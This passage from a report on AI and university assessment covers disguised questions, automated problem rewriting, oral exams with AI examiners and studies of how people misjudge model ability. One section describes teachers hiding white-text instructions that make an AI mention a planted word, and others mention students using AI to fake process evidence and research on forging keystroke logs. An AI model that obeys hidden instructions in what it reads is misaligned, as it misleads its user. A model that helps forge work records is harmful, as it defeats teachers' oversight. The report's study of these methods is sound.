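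This is an access obstacle, because the model never receives the question the student sees. A student can remove it by retyping the number or uploading a screenshot, which contains the characters' shapes but not their hidden codes. Neither study tested screenshots. Alexander and colleagues assumed a "lazy student" who copies and pastes, and didn't check whether students would notice the altered characters.

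One of the paper's preliminary examples is better evidence about ability because it involves no disguise. The researchers deleted the word "rational" from a textbook question, so it asked whether the product of a nonzero number and an irrational number is always irrational. The answer is no, since √2 × √2 = 2. The models answered as if the word were still there and proved the textbook statement. A student who read the question carefully could do better. However, the paper gives no failure rate for changes of this kind, and a model that assumes the user made a typing error will often be right.

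The disguised questions cause problems for students who use screen readers, software that reads text aloud. A screen reader works from the same underlying characters as the chatbot, so it may skip a disguised number or read it as something else. It can't read a picture of a missing sentence unless the teacher adds a description, and if students can copy that description, they can give it to a chatbot. Neither study measured how altered questions affected students who did the work honestly.

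### Hidden instructions that mark copied answers

Some teachers hide an instruction in an assignment, for example in white text on a white background, telling an AI system to mention a banana or an unrelated author. If a student pastes the whole assignment into an AI system and submits the reply without reading it, the out-of-place mention reveals that they used AI.

Hiding an instruction in a question can reveal AI use, but it doesn't show what a model does badly. It works only if the model reads and follows the instruction. A student can defeat it by reading the pasted question, reading the answer before submitting it, or typing the question out. The model may also mention the strange request in its reply.

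A well-chosen word is unlikely to appear by accident, so this method should produce fewer false accusations than judging an essay by its style. But honest students may also come across the instruction. A screen reader can read white text aloud, and the text may become visible when somebody changes the background colour, copies the question into their notes or has it translated. A blind student could then follow what sounds like a normal requirement and face a misconduct charge. Students allowed to ask AI to explain a question could also pick up the word from the explanation, even if they write the answer themselves.

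A teacher who does use the method should therefore treat the planted word in a student's work as a reason to talk to the student, not as proof of cheating. Warning students who use screen readers would protect them, but the warning would probably spread to the rest of the class.

### Rewriting problems automatically

A computer can rewrite a question far more times than a teacher can. In *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?*, Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues (October 2026) had one model rewrite algorithm problems for up to ten rounds while four other models tried to solve them. The system looked for any shortcut the successful models were using and tried to remove it in the next version.

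Models easily fail a question that is wrong or unanswerable, so the researchers checked the rewrites. For each new version, a trusted program had to produce the stated answers to the examples, and a model outside the panel had to solve the question. Three undergraduates then compared 480 rewrites with the originals and judged 20 (4.2%) unfaithful.

Each pair of problems consisted of one with a known efficient algorithm, whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, and one that is NP-complete, for which no such algorithm is known. The two problems can differ only slightly. For example, it is easy for a computer to decide whether two colours are enough to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match, but the same question with three colours is NP-complete. The pairs let the researchers compare a change of wording with a change in the problem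 itself.

The table shows the average scores of 12 models on the original problems and on the final rewrites.

| Type of problem | Original wording | Final rewrite | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient algorithm known | 86.0% | 56.4% | 29.6 points |
| NP-complete | 61.4% | 41.9% | 19.5 points |

The rewriting made it harder to work out what the mathematical problem was, but the problem itself was no harder because its answers and type stayed the same. The rewrites, which averaged 378 words, set the problem in an invented situation, stated limits indirectly, or added true conditions that didn't affect the answer. Wording may not explain the whole fall in performance, however, because when rewording stopped working, the system also searched for test inputs on which the remaining models' programs failed.

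Changing the problem itself also affected scores. Models scored 24.6 points lower on the NP-complete problems than on their easier partners in the original wording, and 14.5 points lower after the rewriting. Sayeedi and colleagues think part of the original gap arose because the standard wordings were familiar. The remaining gap is weak evidence of a weakness specific to AI, since students would probably find the NP-complete problems harder too.

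The averages also overstate how useful the method is to teachers, because they include small models such as Gemma-3-4B, which few students would choose for this work. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94.4% across all the rewritten problems with a known efficient algorithm and 68.4% across the NP-complete ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 90.5% and 62.6%. Even the panel models, which the rewriting was meant to defeat, solved about 71% of the final rewrites of the easier type, those with a known efficient algorithm.

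Each of the 12 models had one attempt to write a program that passed every test. On the NP-complete problems, crashes accounted for 44.1% of the failed test cases, and nearly half of all crashes came from code that was malformed or cut off. A student who ran the program once would see the error message and could paste it back to the model, as the students in Porto did. A coding agent could do this without help.

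No students tried to solve the rewritten problems. The three undergraduates only judged whether the rewrites were faithful. A disguised problem takes longer to read, which could be especially hard on students working in a second language. Researchers could give half of a class the original wording and the other half the rewrite, without AI, and see whether the rewording lowers students' marks by less than it lowers the model's.

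## What teachers changed in real courses

Changing a course takes time and affects real grades, so it can be better evidence of what a teacher believes about AI than advice on a web page. But teachers also change courses because marking takes too long, the department has a new policy, or they suspect cheating. Phil Gressman, a mathematician at the University of Pennsylvania, replaced his written final exam with individual oral exams in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, according to a Newsweek article by Greenwood (2026), *Berkley Professor stops grading homework over AI*. A count of oral exams as evidence of what AI can do would have to exclude his.

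### Kästner's course at Carnegie Mellon

Christian Kästner teaches Machine Learning in Production, an upper-level course on building software around machine learning models, usually to 100 to 170 students. Around 2021, a colleague suggested trying GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, on the course's reading quizzes. Kästner (2026) reports in *How I changed teaching after AI managed to do all my homework* that GPT-3 wrote convincing answers that met his marking criteria without access to the assigned paper, but he changed nothing at the time.

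That small trial counts against advice that became popular two years later, to ask about a specific course reading because the model can't access it. The model didn't need access if general knowledge was enough to pass. For example, one of Kästner's quiz questions gives a scenario and asks for a plausible data problem related to one of four types in the paper. He doesn't say how many quizzes he tried, or whether that question was among them.

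Five years later, AI agents could do all of his assignments, and he had redesigned most of the assessment but had barely changed the learning goals. Because of such delays, the date of a course change is not a reliable sign of when a weakness in the models disappeared.

Kästner's students may now use AI for everything except exams, and they don't have to disclose it. He has dropped every part of his assignments that asked for a written answer, including reflections on what was difficult or how the team could work better. Unless he hides the marking criteria, he sees no way to describe a good answer that a student couldn't have a model write in full. AI-written reflections have earned high marks elsewhere, which is consistent with his view.

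After each assignment, every student has a 15-minute conversation with a teaching assistant. The conversation is graded pass or fail and is worth 20% of the assignment's points. Students see sample questions in advance and could memorise AI-written answers, so the assistants ask follow-up questions. Quite a few students fail the first time, but they can try again without a penalty. With 170 students, one round takes more than 42 hours, not counting retries.

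Kästner regrets some of what he gave up. Research on teaching favours frequent, low-stakes work with feedback, and he says AI is pushing him towards exams. He used to let students resubmit some assignments to regain lost points. He came to think that students were submitting AI output without thinking, waiting for the markers to find the faults, and then fixing only those, so he now deducts 10% for resubmitting. Groups also gave in-class discussion questions to a model. He has still kept most of these low-stakes exercises, because he thinks they help the students who want to learn. He didn't want to return to the system he knew as a student in Germany, where one exam often decided the whole grade and 50–80% of students failed or dropped out.

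Only some of these changes are evidence about what AI can do. Kästner dropped written reflections because he judged that a model could do them well. The resubmission penalty responds to how students behaved, and if anything it suggests that the AI's first attempts still contained faults for markers to find.

### Turner's doubts and Borcherds's homework

Stephen Turner teaches data science at the University of Virginia, where colleagues kept telling him to redesign assignments so that AI couldn't do them. Turner (2025) replied in *How do you design AI-resistant assignments?* that he didn't know how. He thought it might have been possible with GPT-3.5. He wrote in December 2025 that truly resistant take-home work for undergraduates or first-year graduate students "feels impossible" with GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3. He said handwritten in-class exams and advanced PhD courses might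 be exceptions.

Turner reports no trial and wasn't teaching that year, so his post is evidence of lost confidence among people who know the tools well. He asked GPT-5.1 for ideas and found its suggestions "weren't terrible".

Richard Borcherds, a Berkeley mathematician and Fields Medalist, now gives credit for handing in homework on time, whether or not the answers are right. Greenwood quotes him as saying that grading for correctness gives students "a huge incentive" to use AI and penalises honest students. He also said that there was no easy way to tell AI work from human work, and that obvious AI mistakes were becoming rarer. He called his solution "not a very good system" but had no better one.

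Borcherds's argument is mainly about incentives, but it depends on AI usually getting the homework right. Otherwise, grading for correctness would punish the students who used it. He has also abandoned his broader view from five years earlier that mathematics was relatively protected from AI.

Grades in real courses suggest that both men had reason to worry. Igor Chirikov of Berkeley studied more than 500,000 grades from a large research university in Texas. In courses where AI could do much of the assessed work, the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points from its 2022 level, according to Times Higher Education's *Grade inflation much higher in ‘AI-exposed’ degrees*. That was a 30% rise, so the share must have gone from about 43% to about 56%. The Decoder's *AI is inflating student grades, and the effect points to outsourced work* reports that the effect appeared mainly in homework,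 which is hard to explain by better teaching or more lenient grading alone.

The average on a midterm in advanced mathematical economics at Brown University was 96, up from the 60s to 80s in earlier years, and nearly half of the class scored 100. *An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating* (Svrluga, 2026) reports that the professor, Roberto Serrano, then ran the exam through ChatGPT, which solved one problem in an odd, convoluted way. We can't tell from grades like these how well a model would do on its own, because nobody knows which students used one or how much they changed its answers.

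### Requiring evidence of process

Many guides advise teachers to ask for drafts, chat logs, version histories or a written account of how the student worked. The advice depends on another prediction, that AI can produce an essay but not a convincing record of somebody writing it.

Teachers who have collected process evidence, or records of how students did their work, don't trust it much. In July 2026, 73 people joined an online workshop on computing assignments. Akbar, Challen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?*, summarise the mood as "valued but not trusted". In the session on fairness, participants agreed that they didn't grade the process evidence they collected. One teacher had asked for transcripts of students evaluating AI output, and the students used AI to produce the evaluations too. Another had switched to video and found that students were using AI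 to write the scripts. Nobody at the workshop could name a kind of process evidence that AI couldn't generate.

Process records would be unreliable even if AI couldn't fake them. Some students leave out certain uses of AI, and some no longer think of the AI answer above their search results as AI. Others declare no AI use to avoid writing out the details.

Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 computer science students and six instructors for *Relying on LLMs*, and found instructors moving from banning language models towards grading students' prompts and usage logs. Six instructors are too few to show how common this is.

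Version histories and keystroke logs are harder to fake than a reflection because software records them automatically. Some workshop participants look through version histories for large, sudden changes. But *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection*, a January 2026 paper, is about ways to forge keystroke timing.

Even genuine keystroke logs can be hard to interpret. *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (Fowles, Falor et al., 2026) compares logs from two years of an introductory programming course at Utah State University. In autumn 2024, when the course banned AI, 61.0% of the characters students entered were pasted. A year later, when the course encouraged AI, 68.1% were. The study counted any insertion of more than two characters as pasted, which could include AI code, a suggestion from the editor, or a student's own lines moved from elsewhere.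 The rise is useful evidence about the class as a whole, but a teacher couldn't tell from a high share of pasted code whether a particular student had used AI.

There seems to be no published test of whether markers can tell real drafts and logs from generated ones. A teacher could easily run one by collecting records from students who had worked under supervision and mixing in generated ones.

### Agents in online courses

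Agents matter most in online courses with no live sessions or supervised exams, because the student never has to be present. There seems to be no systematic study of agents taking whole online courses, and the available evidence is mostly teachers' own judgements about particular assignments.

Kästner's is the strongest of these because it covers every assignment in a demanding course. *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework*, a 2026 paper on a course at the University of Washington Bothell, states that language models can complete most of the assignments in introductory AI. The course's 2023 policy didn't mention AI tools, but in 2026 the course required them. At the July workshop, a teacher who had set an open-ended systems project expected that an agent could now complete it from her specification.

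None of these accounts reports marks or how often a person had to help. Anand's trial of his data science exam did record the help, and the agent failed most clearly on a question that needed tokens from other students. A proper study could enrol test accounts with the university's permission, as the researchers at Reading did for their exams. It would sample ordinary courses, record every human intervention, and use markers who didn't know about the experiment.

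Supervising distance students is difficult too. Participants at the workshop said live oral exams were impractical for short online courses with 50 to 70 students in different time zones. Remote proctoring, in which software records students during an exam and flags suspicious behaviour, had given people more footage to review. Privacy law rules out some kinds of recording in some countries.

### The cost and reliability of oral exams

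European business schools are turning to oral defences and pen-and-paper work, according to Times Higher Education's *Business schools bring back oral defences as student AI use rises* (2026). A theory of computation course described in *Test-Driven, AI-Assisted Learning* (2026) replaced its lectures with weekly closed-book tests. Rachel Weber, an urban planning professor at Harvard, told Lamb that she would still let students do some work at home with AI, then build on it in class, where it becomes clear who had struggled with it and who hadn't.

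Oral exams take more of examiners' time as the number of students grows, a problem that *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) finds throughout earlier research. One response is to keep the exams very short. A programming course at the University of Washington used three rounds of interviews, each about five minutes long. In *Code Interviews*, Kannam, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that having teaching assistants run interviews in their sections allowed for larger classes but left the assistants fewer chances to give guidance.

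Another response is to have AI ask the questions. *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) describes an AI system that questioned 247 students at Bar-Ilan University in Israel about specific lines of code they had submitted. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) describes a final exam at New York University in which a talking AI examined students and three language models graded the transcripts. The table compares both with two courses where people examined the students. The figures for the largest course come from a study by Ellis and colleagues, cited in *Explain Your Code*.

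| Course | Students | Exam | Cost | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory computing, staff examiners | 628 | Two of 5 minutes | About 180 staff hours | Correlation of 0.34 between a student's two scores |
| Utah State, teaching assistants | 96 | 15 minutes after every assignment | About 24 hours per round | Not reported |
| Bar-Ilan, AI examiner, typed | 247 | 16 minutes, usually twice | At most $1.37 per exam for the model, plus about 40 staff hours to run | Correlation of 0.31 between a student's two scores |
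| New York University, AI examiner, spoken | 36, then 37 | 22, then 30 minutes on average | Under $1 per exam for grading, plus a $99 monthly voice subscription | All three AI graders agreed on 74%, then 86%, of scores |

A correlation of 0.34 is low for something that affects grades. If scores follow a bell curve, a student who does better than another on the first exam will also do better on the second only about 61% of the time. The Bar-Ilan figure partly reflects real differences in understanding, because the two exams covered different programs. The grading itself was stable, and scores typically moved by less than two points out of 100 when the researchers had the AI mark the same transcripts again. Averaging several short exams would give a fairer grade than relying on one.

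In New York, the three models initially graded separately and agreed on only 29% of scores in the first term and 49% in the second. They reached the higher agreement in the table after reading each other's assessments, which may have made their scores more similar without making them more accurate.

The AI graders in New York were also stricter than human evaluators, according to Sarne and colleagues. At Bar-Ilan, no human examiner graded the same students for comparison, but all five appeals against an oral mark succeeded. A separate AI reviewer took points off 148 of 216 submissions for a fault in a file the staff had supplied.

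The Bar-Ilan results show that when students are allowed to use AI, a working program is weak evidence that they understand it. On one exercise, 99.4% of the examined students scored at least 90 on the automatic tests, but their oral scores ranged from 15 to 93.

At Utah State, the interviews made up 70% of each assignment's grade. Scores on two supervised exams, with the same questions each year, didn't change significantly from the years when the course banned AI. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the interviews protected students' learning, because the instructor moved the lectures to video at the same time and no group could use AI without being interviewed.

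A controlled experiment could help settle this. Kästner mentions that Stanford's introductory AI course, CS221, is apparently running one this autumn on conversations about assignments. No results seem to be public yet.

### Does an oral exam reward fluency?

In *In the scramble to AI-proof assessment, fluency isn’t competence*, Glenn Hurst (2026) of the University of York objects that universities are adopting oral exams without changing how they mark them. Some marking schemes reward "confident delivery" or a "prompt and concise response", but about 1% of adults stammer, and for them a long pause is not a sign of how well they know the subject. He thinks 25% extra time does little for somebody whose speech is blocked, but that excusing these students altogether would deprive them of practice.

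Hurst's simplest remedy is to stop marking students on delivery unless the course teaches public speaking. This doesn't weaken the exam as a check on who did the work. He also suggests letting students submit a recorded video and answer questions later in writing, and he expects this to keep the protection against AI. But that protection came from making students answer on the spot. Hurst doesn't discuss the risk that a student could get AI to write both the script and the answers, as the workshop's experience with video suggests.

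Kästner responds to a related worry, about anxious students and strict examiners, by noting that students can retry without penalty, so a student who gets a harsh assistant loses time but no points. He adds that written exams make people anxious too, and that talking about technical work is part of what his course teaches. A history lecturer whose course has no such goal couldn't use the last argument.

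Having students type their answers in a supervised room, as at Bar-Ilan, avoids the problem of speech and keeps AI out. It may create a milder version of the same bias, because students who typed more got higher scores. The scores also correlated with students' grades in the rest of their degree, at about 0.42 on the last exercise. Controlling for the number of words typed lowered the correlation to 0.35, so length explained some of it but not most.

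### Which changes still depend on a weakness in AI

Some teachers still set take-home work that they expect models to do badly. In *Assessing students in the era of AI*, Henley (2025) found colleagues making programming assignments much more complex, or leaving out details because a precise specification makes the task easy for AI. At the July workshop, two teachers asked for a diagram or a video instead of text. Another had built a semester-long project around models' difficulty in handling two connected parts of a program at once.

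The teachers don't expect these designs to last. One workshop facilitator guessed that an AI-resistant programming assignment survives for about a semester. A cybersecurity teacher set problems that took real work even with AI's help, but seven or eight months later AI simply solved them.

Kästner's conversations, Utah State's interviews, weekly closed-book tests and short business cases read in class all depend on supervision, so the fact that teachers still use them isn't evidence of a weakness in the models. Borcherds no longer checks whether homework answers are right, so the credit he gives for homework doesn't depend on a weakness either.

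The Bar-Ilan exam shows this most clearly, because students type their answers and a model could do the same. A locked-down computer in a room with two cameras kept students from using AI. Sarne and colleagues acknowledge that without such a room, a course would be less sure who was answering. They could test whether a model can pass by having their AI examiner question another model about the same programs.

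## What people expect models to find hard

A teacher who redesigns an assignment has to guess what a model will do badly. Most of these guesses come from folk models, which are informal theories of what AI does well or badly. Four recur throughout the guidance. The first is that whatever is hard for people is hard for models. The second is that "higher-order" thinking, such as analysis and judgement, is safe from AI while recall is not. The third, held by many writers, is that personal and creative work needs a human. The fourth, common among people who have watched a model fail at something, is that it will keep failing at it.

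No published study seems to ask teachers to predict a model's marks on particular questions. The nearest is *Generative AI in Higher Education: Evidence from a Liberal Arts College* (2025), in which instructors and students ranked ten academic tasks by whether AI is more likely to work with the student or to do the task for them. The two groups largely agreed, with a correlation of 0.79 between their average rankings. Both put writing essays and creating images among the tasks that AI does for the student. But the ranking is about how students use AI, and a student can have AI write an essay even if it writes it badly. Most of the evidence on expectations therefore comes from students and paid survey participants.

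### Warwick's two percentages

The University of Warwick's *How ChatGPT Performed on University-Level Work* reports that 72% of students agreed that AI "usually gives the wrong answer" to mathematics and statistics questions. It compares this with the project's own test, in which GPT-4o solved 67% of the questions to a first-class standard (a mark of at least 70%). The page is undated, but the work is probably from 2024, because OpenAI released GPT-4o that May and the project's report has a chapter on o1, which came out that September.

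The 72% is a share of students and the 67% is a share of questions, so comparing them doesn't show how wrong the students were. A student who agreed with the statement might have thought that AI gets 45% of questions right, or 5%. An answer counted as wrong can also earn most of the marks if the only slip is in the last line. Some students may have had an older free version of ChatGPT in mind.

The page also gives 67% as the AI's expected score, which would be an average mark. The yearly averages, weighted by the number of questions, do come to 67%. The share of first-class answers could also be 67% by coincidence, or the page may describe one number in two ways.

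GPT-4o averaged 74% on 57 first-year questions, close to the upper quartile for statistics students. It averaged 54% on 14 second-year questions and 55% on 16 from the third and fourth years, close to the lower quartile. "Usually wrong" describes the first-year result poorly. It fits the later results somewhat better, although a mark in the fifties is still a comfortable pass.

A better survey would have shown students some of the 87 questions and asked them to predict the mark for each.

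### Is it hard for both?

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, studied how people predict ChatGPT's performance on mathematics questions. They took 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test and measured each one's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% right, compared with 67% for people, but it was no more likely to fail the questions people found hard than the questions people found easy. Then 222 participants predicted how a randomly chosen person would do and 911 predicted how ChatGPT would do, with both groups earning money for accurate predictions.

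Participants expected ChatGPT to struggle with the questions that people struggle with. A question's difficulty for people affected these predictions about half as much as it affected predictions about people, but for this model and this test it should have had almost no effect. Participants also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy question than when it failed a hard one. That would be sensible with a student, since a student who can't do the easy questions probably can't do the hard ones.

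Practice did not fully correct this belief. In a further experiment, participants chose 60 times whether to give a question to a person or an AI, and learned each time whether their choice had succeeded. People got 78% of the easy questions and 23% of the hard ones right, while the AI got 66% of both. The best policy was to give people the easy questions and the AI the hard ones, which would yield about 14.4 right answers out of 20. In the end, 34% of participants gave everything to the AI, which would yield 13.2. That share fell to 15% in a group that saw the AI without its name or human-like manner. Dreyfuss and Raux chose the questions to make this mistake likely, and each group had fewer than 60 people, so the 34% is not an estimate of how common the mistake is elsewhere.

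Other research has found that human difficulty does predict where models fail. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models, up to GPT-4, on five kinds of task, including addition and anagrams. Accuracy fell as the tasks became harder for people. This doesn't necessarily contradict Dreyfuss and Raux. Zhou and colleagues often compared easy and hard versions of the same task, such as adding two-digit and 100-digit numbers, where the hard version is more work for people and models alike. School mathematics questions also differ in topic and wording, and those differences probably have more to do with a model's errors than how many children get the questions wrong.

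Even where models failed more often on harder items, Zhou and colleagues found hardly any difficulty level at which they were reliable. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard items, with no clear improvement on easy ones. So a teacher couldn't assume that a model that solved the hard part of an assignment would get the easy part right.

The link between what students find hard and what models find hard also weakens as models improve. *On the robustness of ChatGPT in teaching Korean Mathematics* (2025) reports that ChatGPT got nearly all of the two-point questions right but only about half of the four-point ones. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) includes a test of several models on real assignment questions, with ten attempts at each. On game theory, the earlier models did worse on the medium and hard questions,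 but the gap was narrowing with newer models. On Python programming, the models scored close to full marks at every level, so their scores barely varied with the difficulty for students.

*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger comparison, in which more than 20 models rated the difficulty of 4,183 questions that real students had answered. The correlation between the models' ratings and the students' results averaged 0.28, where 1 would mean the same order of difficulty and 0 no relation. Ranking the questions by how many models got them wrong matched the students' results even less well. Many questions that students found hard were trivial for the models.

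The match between what is hard for models and what is hard for students varies by subject. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) found correlations of 0.32 to 0.56 on one set of English reading questions. On some 4th-grade history questions, the correlation was negative, so the models tended to do worse on questions that more children got right.

Li and colleagues' results also bear on the advice to ask a chatbot how easily AI could do an assignment, because a model's difficulty ratings barely predicted which questions it would get wrong. Those ratings were estimates of difficulty for students, so asking the model directly about its own chances might work better. Models may be improving at judging what is hard for people, though that doesn't show a teacher whether a model can answer the question. In *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical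 Item Difficulty Prediction* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026), Claude Opus 5's ratings had correlations of 0.44 and 0.49 with the real difficulty of questions on two medical licensing exams. GPT-5's correlation in the earlier study was 0.36, on a larger set that included the questions from one of those exams.

Some teachers expect models to struggle with questions that are long or have complicated wording, but this wasn't true even of early ChatGPT. In *A Study on the Vulnerability of Test Questions against ChatGPT-based Cheating*, Ram and Qian (2024) gave it more than 11,000 medical entrance questions, and it got about 60% right. Neither a question's length nor any of ten measures of its vocabulary and readability affected accuracy. Accuracy did vary by topic, with 72% right in psychiatry and 48% in dentistry. The largest effect, which few teachers would have guessed, came from questions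 where "all of the above" was an option but not the answer. ChatGPT got 16% of these right.

Ram and Qian also trained a program to predict which questions ChatGPT would get right. It was correct about 60% of the time, which is no better than predicting that ChatGPT would get every question right.

### Bloom's taxonomy as a guide to what AI can't do

Bloom's taxonomy, which dates from 1956, ranks thinking skills, and teachers use it to plan courses and exams. The version that most teachers now use has six levels, from remembering at the bottom to creating at the top. According to an opinion piece in Education Week (2026), creation, meaning combining one's own knowledge and experience into a final product, used to count as the most complex level. If the higher levels are harder, and if models fail at what is hard, teachers can protect an assignment by moving it up the ranking.

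Oregon State University Ecampus, the university's online teaching unit, published a widely shared table based on the taxonomy in summer 2023. The accompanying guide, *Advancing meaningful learning in the age of AI* (2023), describes what AI tools could do at each level and which "distinctive human skills" teachers could emphasise instead. It marks two levels, remembering and analysing, as more likely to need changes. The staff wrote that their own experiments had "debunked" the notion that only the bottom levels were at risk.

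The last column of the table below gives scores from *Assessing LLMs for Front-end Software Architecture Knowledge* (2025), which tested one model on 43 questions.

| Level | Example of a task | Oregon State's advice, 2023 | Model's score on software questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember | List basic facts about an event | Change likely | 83% |
| Understand | Put a concept in different words | Review | 94% |
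| Apply | Use a known method on an industry problem | Review | 88% |
| Analyse | Find trends in a data set | Change likely | 100% |
| Evaluate | Judge work against a rubric | Review | 94% |
| Create | Design a product or plan | Review | 100% |

The model did worst on recall, where people expect it to do best. However, each level had only about seven questions, so the gap between 83% and 100% is roughly one question.

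*Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) tested several models on multiple-choice questions at the first four levels of the taxonomy. On questions about diet, the models did better at remembering and applying than at analysing. On questions about teaching, they did worse at remembering, understanding and applying than at analysing. In the 32 courses at New York University Abu Dhabi, too, ChatGPT's performance was closer to the students' on the most demanding questions than on the intermediate ones.

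The taxonomy may be a poor guide to what models can do because it leaves out where the information comes from. A question about an obscure date is at the lowest level, but a model without search can answer it only if the date was in its training data. Analyzing two pages of text is at a higher level, but the student pastes in the text along with the question. A student who has revised for the exam may well find the date easier than the analysis.

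Some teaching centres take the opposite view. Duke Kunshan University's *Bloom's Taxonomy Revisited* suggests that AI may have turned the hierarchy "upside down", because it often excels at creation and analysis while failing to recall well-known facts. The diet questions don't fit that pattern either.

Ohio State University's *Transcript for Bloom's Taxonomy Revisited graphic* reproduces the first version of Oregon State's table, which had a column headed "AI Capabilities". Oregon State University Ecampus' *Bloom’s Taxonomy Revisited* (2024) replaces that column with one on how AI can supplement learning. It keeps the column of distinctive human skills, which now includes lived experience, intuition and judgement at the top level.

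### Personal and creative work

Many of these human skills are exercised in a person's mind, but a marker sees only the essay. The 2023 guide says that AI doesn't replicate "the qualities of human consciousness", such as self-interrogation. That may be true, but the same guide says that AI can construct believable stories about human experiences if given personal details, which is all a student needs it to do.

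Montclair State University's *Teaching with ChatGPT*, last modified in September 2024, links to Oregon State's table and makes a much bolder claim. It says AI remains "quite weak" at reflecting and "envisioning a future", and encourages teachers to tell students that AI won't produce strong work in either area. By then ChatGPT's reflections had outscored those of pharmacy students, though the markers may have known which were which. A student who tests the teacher's claim and gets a decent reflection may also stop believing the teacher's other warnings about AI.

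Many ordinary users also believe that AI is better at facts than at creative work. People interviewed for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) thought ChatGPT did better on simple or logical prompts and struggled with creative ones. One found it "more correct for logical or factual questions" than for analysis of society. But most of Warwick's students thought it usually got mathematics wrong, so people disagree about which subjects AI is bad at. The impression that AI is better at facts may come partly from the fact that it is easier to call a factual answer correct than a poem.

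According to a handout from the University of Wisconsin-Stevens Point, people apply judgement when they create, so "our creations are rarely 'wrong.'" This may be too strong, since first-year students' essays often contain errors.

### What people conclude from one answer

A teacher who sees ChatGPT fail one question has to decide whether the failure applies only to that question, to every question about the local pond, or to science in general. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make such inferences.

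Participants first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks, and the researchers collected 18,972 such judgements. For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates, so the researchers trained a program to find pairs that would change them, and concentrated on those. For example, seeing a model get a chemistry question wrong was likely to change people's expectations about a question on metabolism.

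Wrong answers had more influence than right ones. The program put the average chance that somebody would change their estimate at 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. This can be rational, since a failure is more informative to somebody who expected success. But a single wrong answer may be due to chance, and a teacher who judges a whole type of assignment by it will often be mistaken.

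Correct answers also misled people. Participants who saw a model calculate an economic quantity correctly became more confident that it could solve a basic arithmetic problem, which Llama-2 then got wrong. Vafa and colleagues show that people can therefore get worse results from a more capable model. For example, one model might be able to do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user might trust the first model only with arithmetic but the second with all mathematics. The user would then get more wrong answers from the second model, even though it can do everything the first can.

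The experiment supports this only weakly. Of eight models, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best when a mistake counted no more than a missed opportunity, and worst when users needed to be 99% sure before relying on an answer. But in that strict case, all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392. The expectations also came from the program imitating the participants, and the models are now old.

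Odd mistakes damage trust more than ordinary ones. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents useless answers from a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Some answers were near misses, such as advice on where to install a car seat when the user had asked which brand to buy. Others had little to do with the question. Parents rated both kinds as equally useless, but 49% of those who saw the near misses chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who saw the unrelated answers. The chatbot was highly accurate overall. A teacher who has seen a chatbot give an absurd answer may similarly underrate its next one.

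People have been wrong to think a failure was permanent even when researchers had documented it carefully. One study reported that language models misunderstood short puzzle statements that people understood reasonably well. *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better Than Humans* repeated the test, and o1-mini and GPT-5 got everything right. So did Llama-2, a much older model, when the researchers compared the probabilities it assigned to the right and wrong answers instead of reading what it wrote. People did worse than many of the models once they could no longer reread the statements. Part of the reported weakness therefore came from how the original study tested models and people.

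### When people expect too much

Folk models also make people overestimate AI. Somebody who believes that hard questions are hard for everyone will assume that an AI that answers a hard question well will also get the easy ones right. The participants who gave the AI all the mathematics questions, including the easy ones that people answered better, made this mistake. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people overestimated AI agents relative to themselves, and that they expected an agent that was good at one thing to be good at others, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. Professionals can make the same error. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) cites a study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 could make management consultants' work worse on a task outside its abilities.

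Students can overestimate how much AI helps them. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who had not been given AI thought it would have raised their test scores by 25.5 percentage points, but the real effect was 3.9 points. Students who had been given AI expected 3.0, so experience seems to have made their estimates much more accurate. The students without AI misjudged its benefit to a student, which can be small even when the model answers every question correctly.

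People are also poor at predicting when they will use AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), almost nobody said they would use it to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% did. More than 21% used it to work out what day comes two days after Monday. This is a problem for assignments that rely on students finding it silly to use AI for a small task, such as choosing a classmate's most thought-provoking comment.

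### Expecting progress to be slow

People can judge a model's current ability correctly and still misjudge how fast models will improve. Caplan's D was a fair mark for ChatGPT, but he expected an A to take years, and it took about three months. A teacher can correct a mistaken belief about present ability in an afternoon by giving the task to a good model and marking the result, but testing today's model won't show that a forecast is too slow.

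Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that the general public and superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months typically took six to 18 months.

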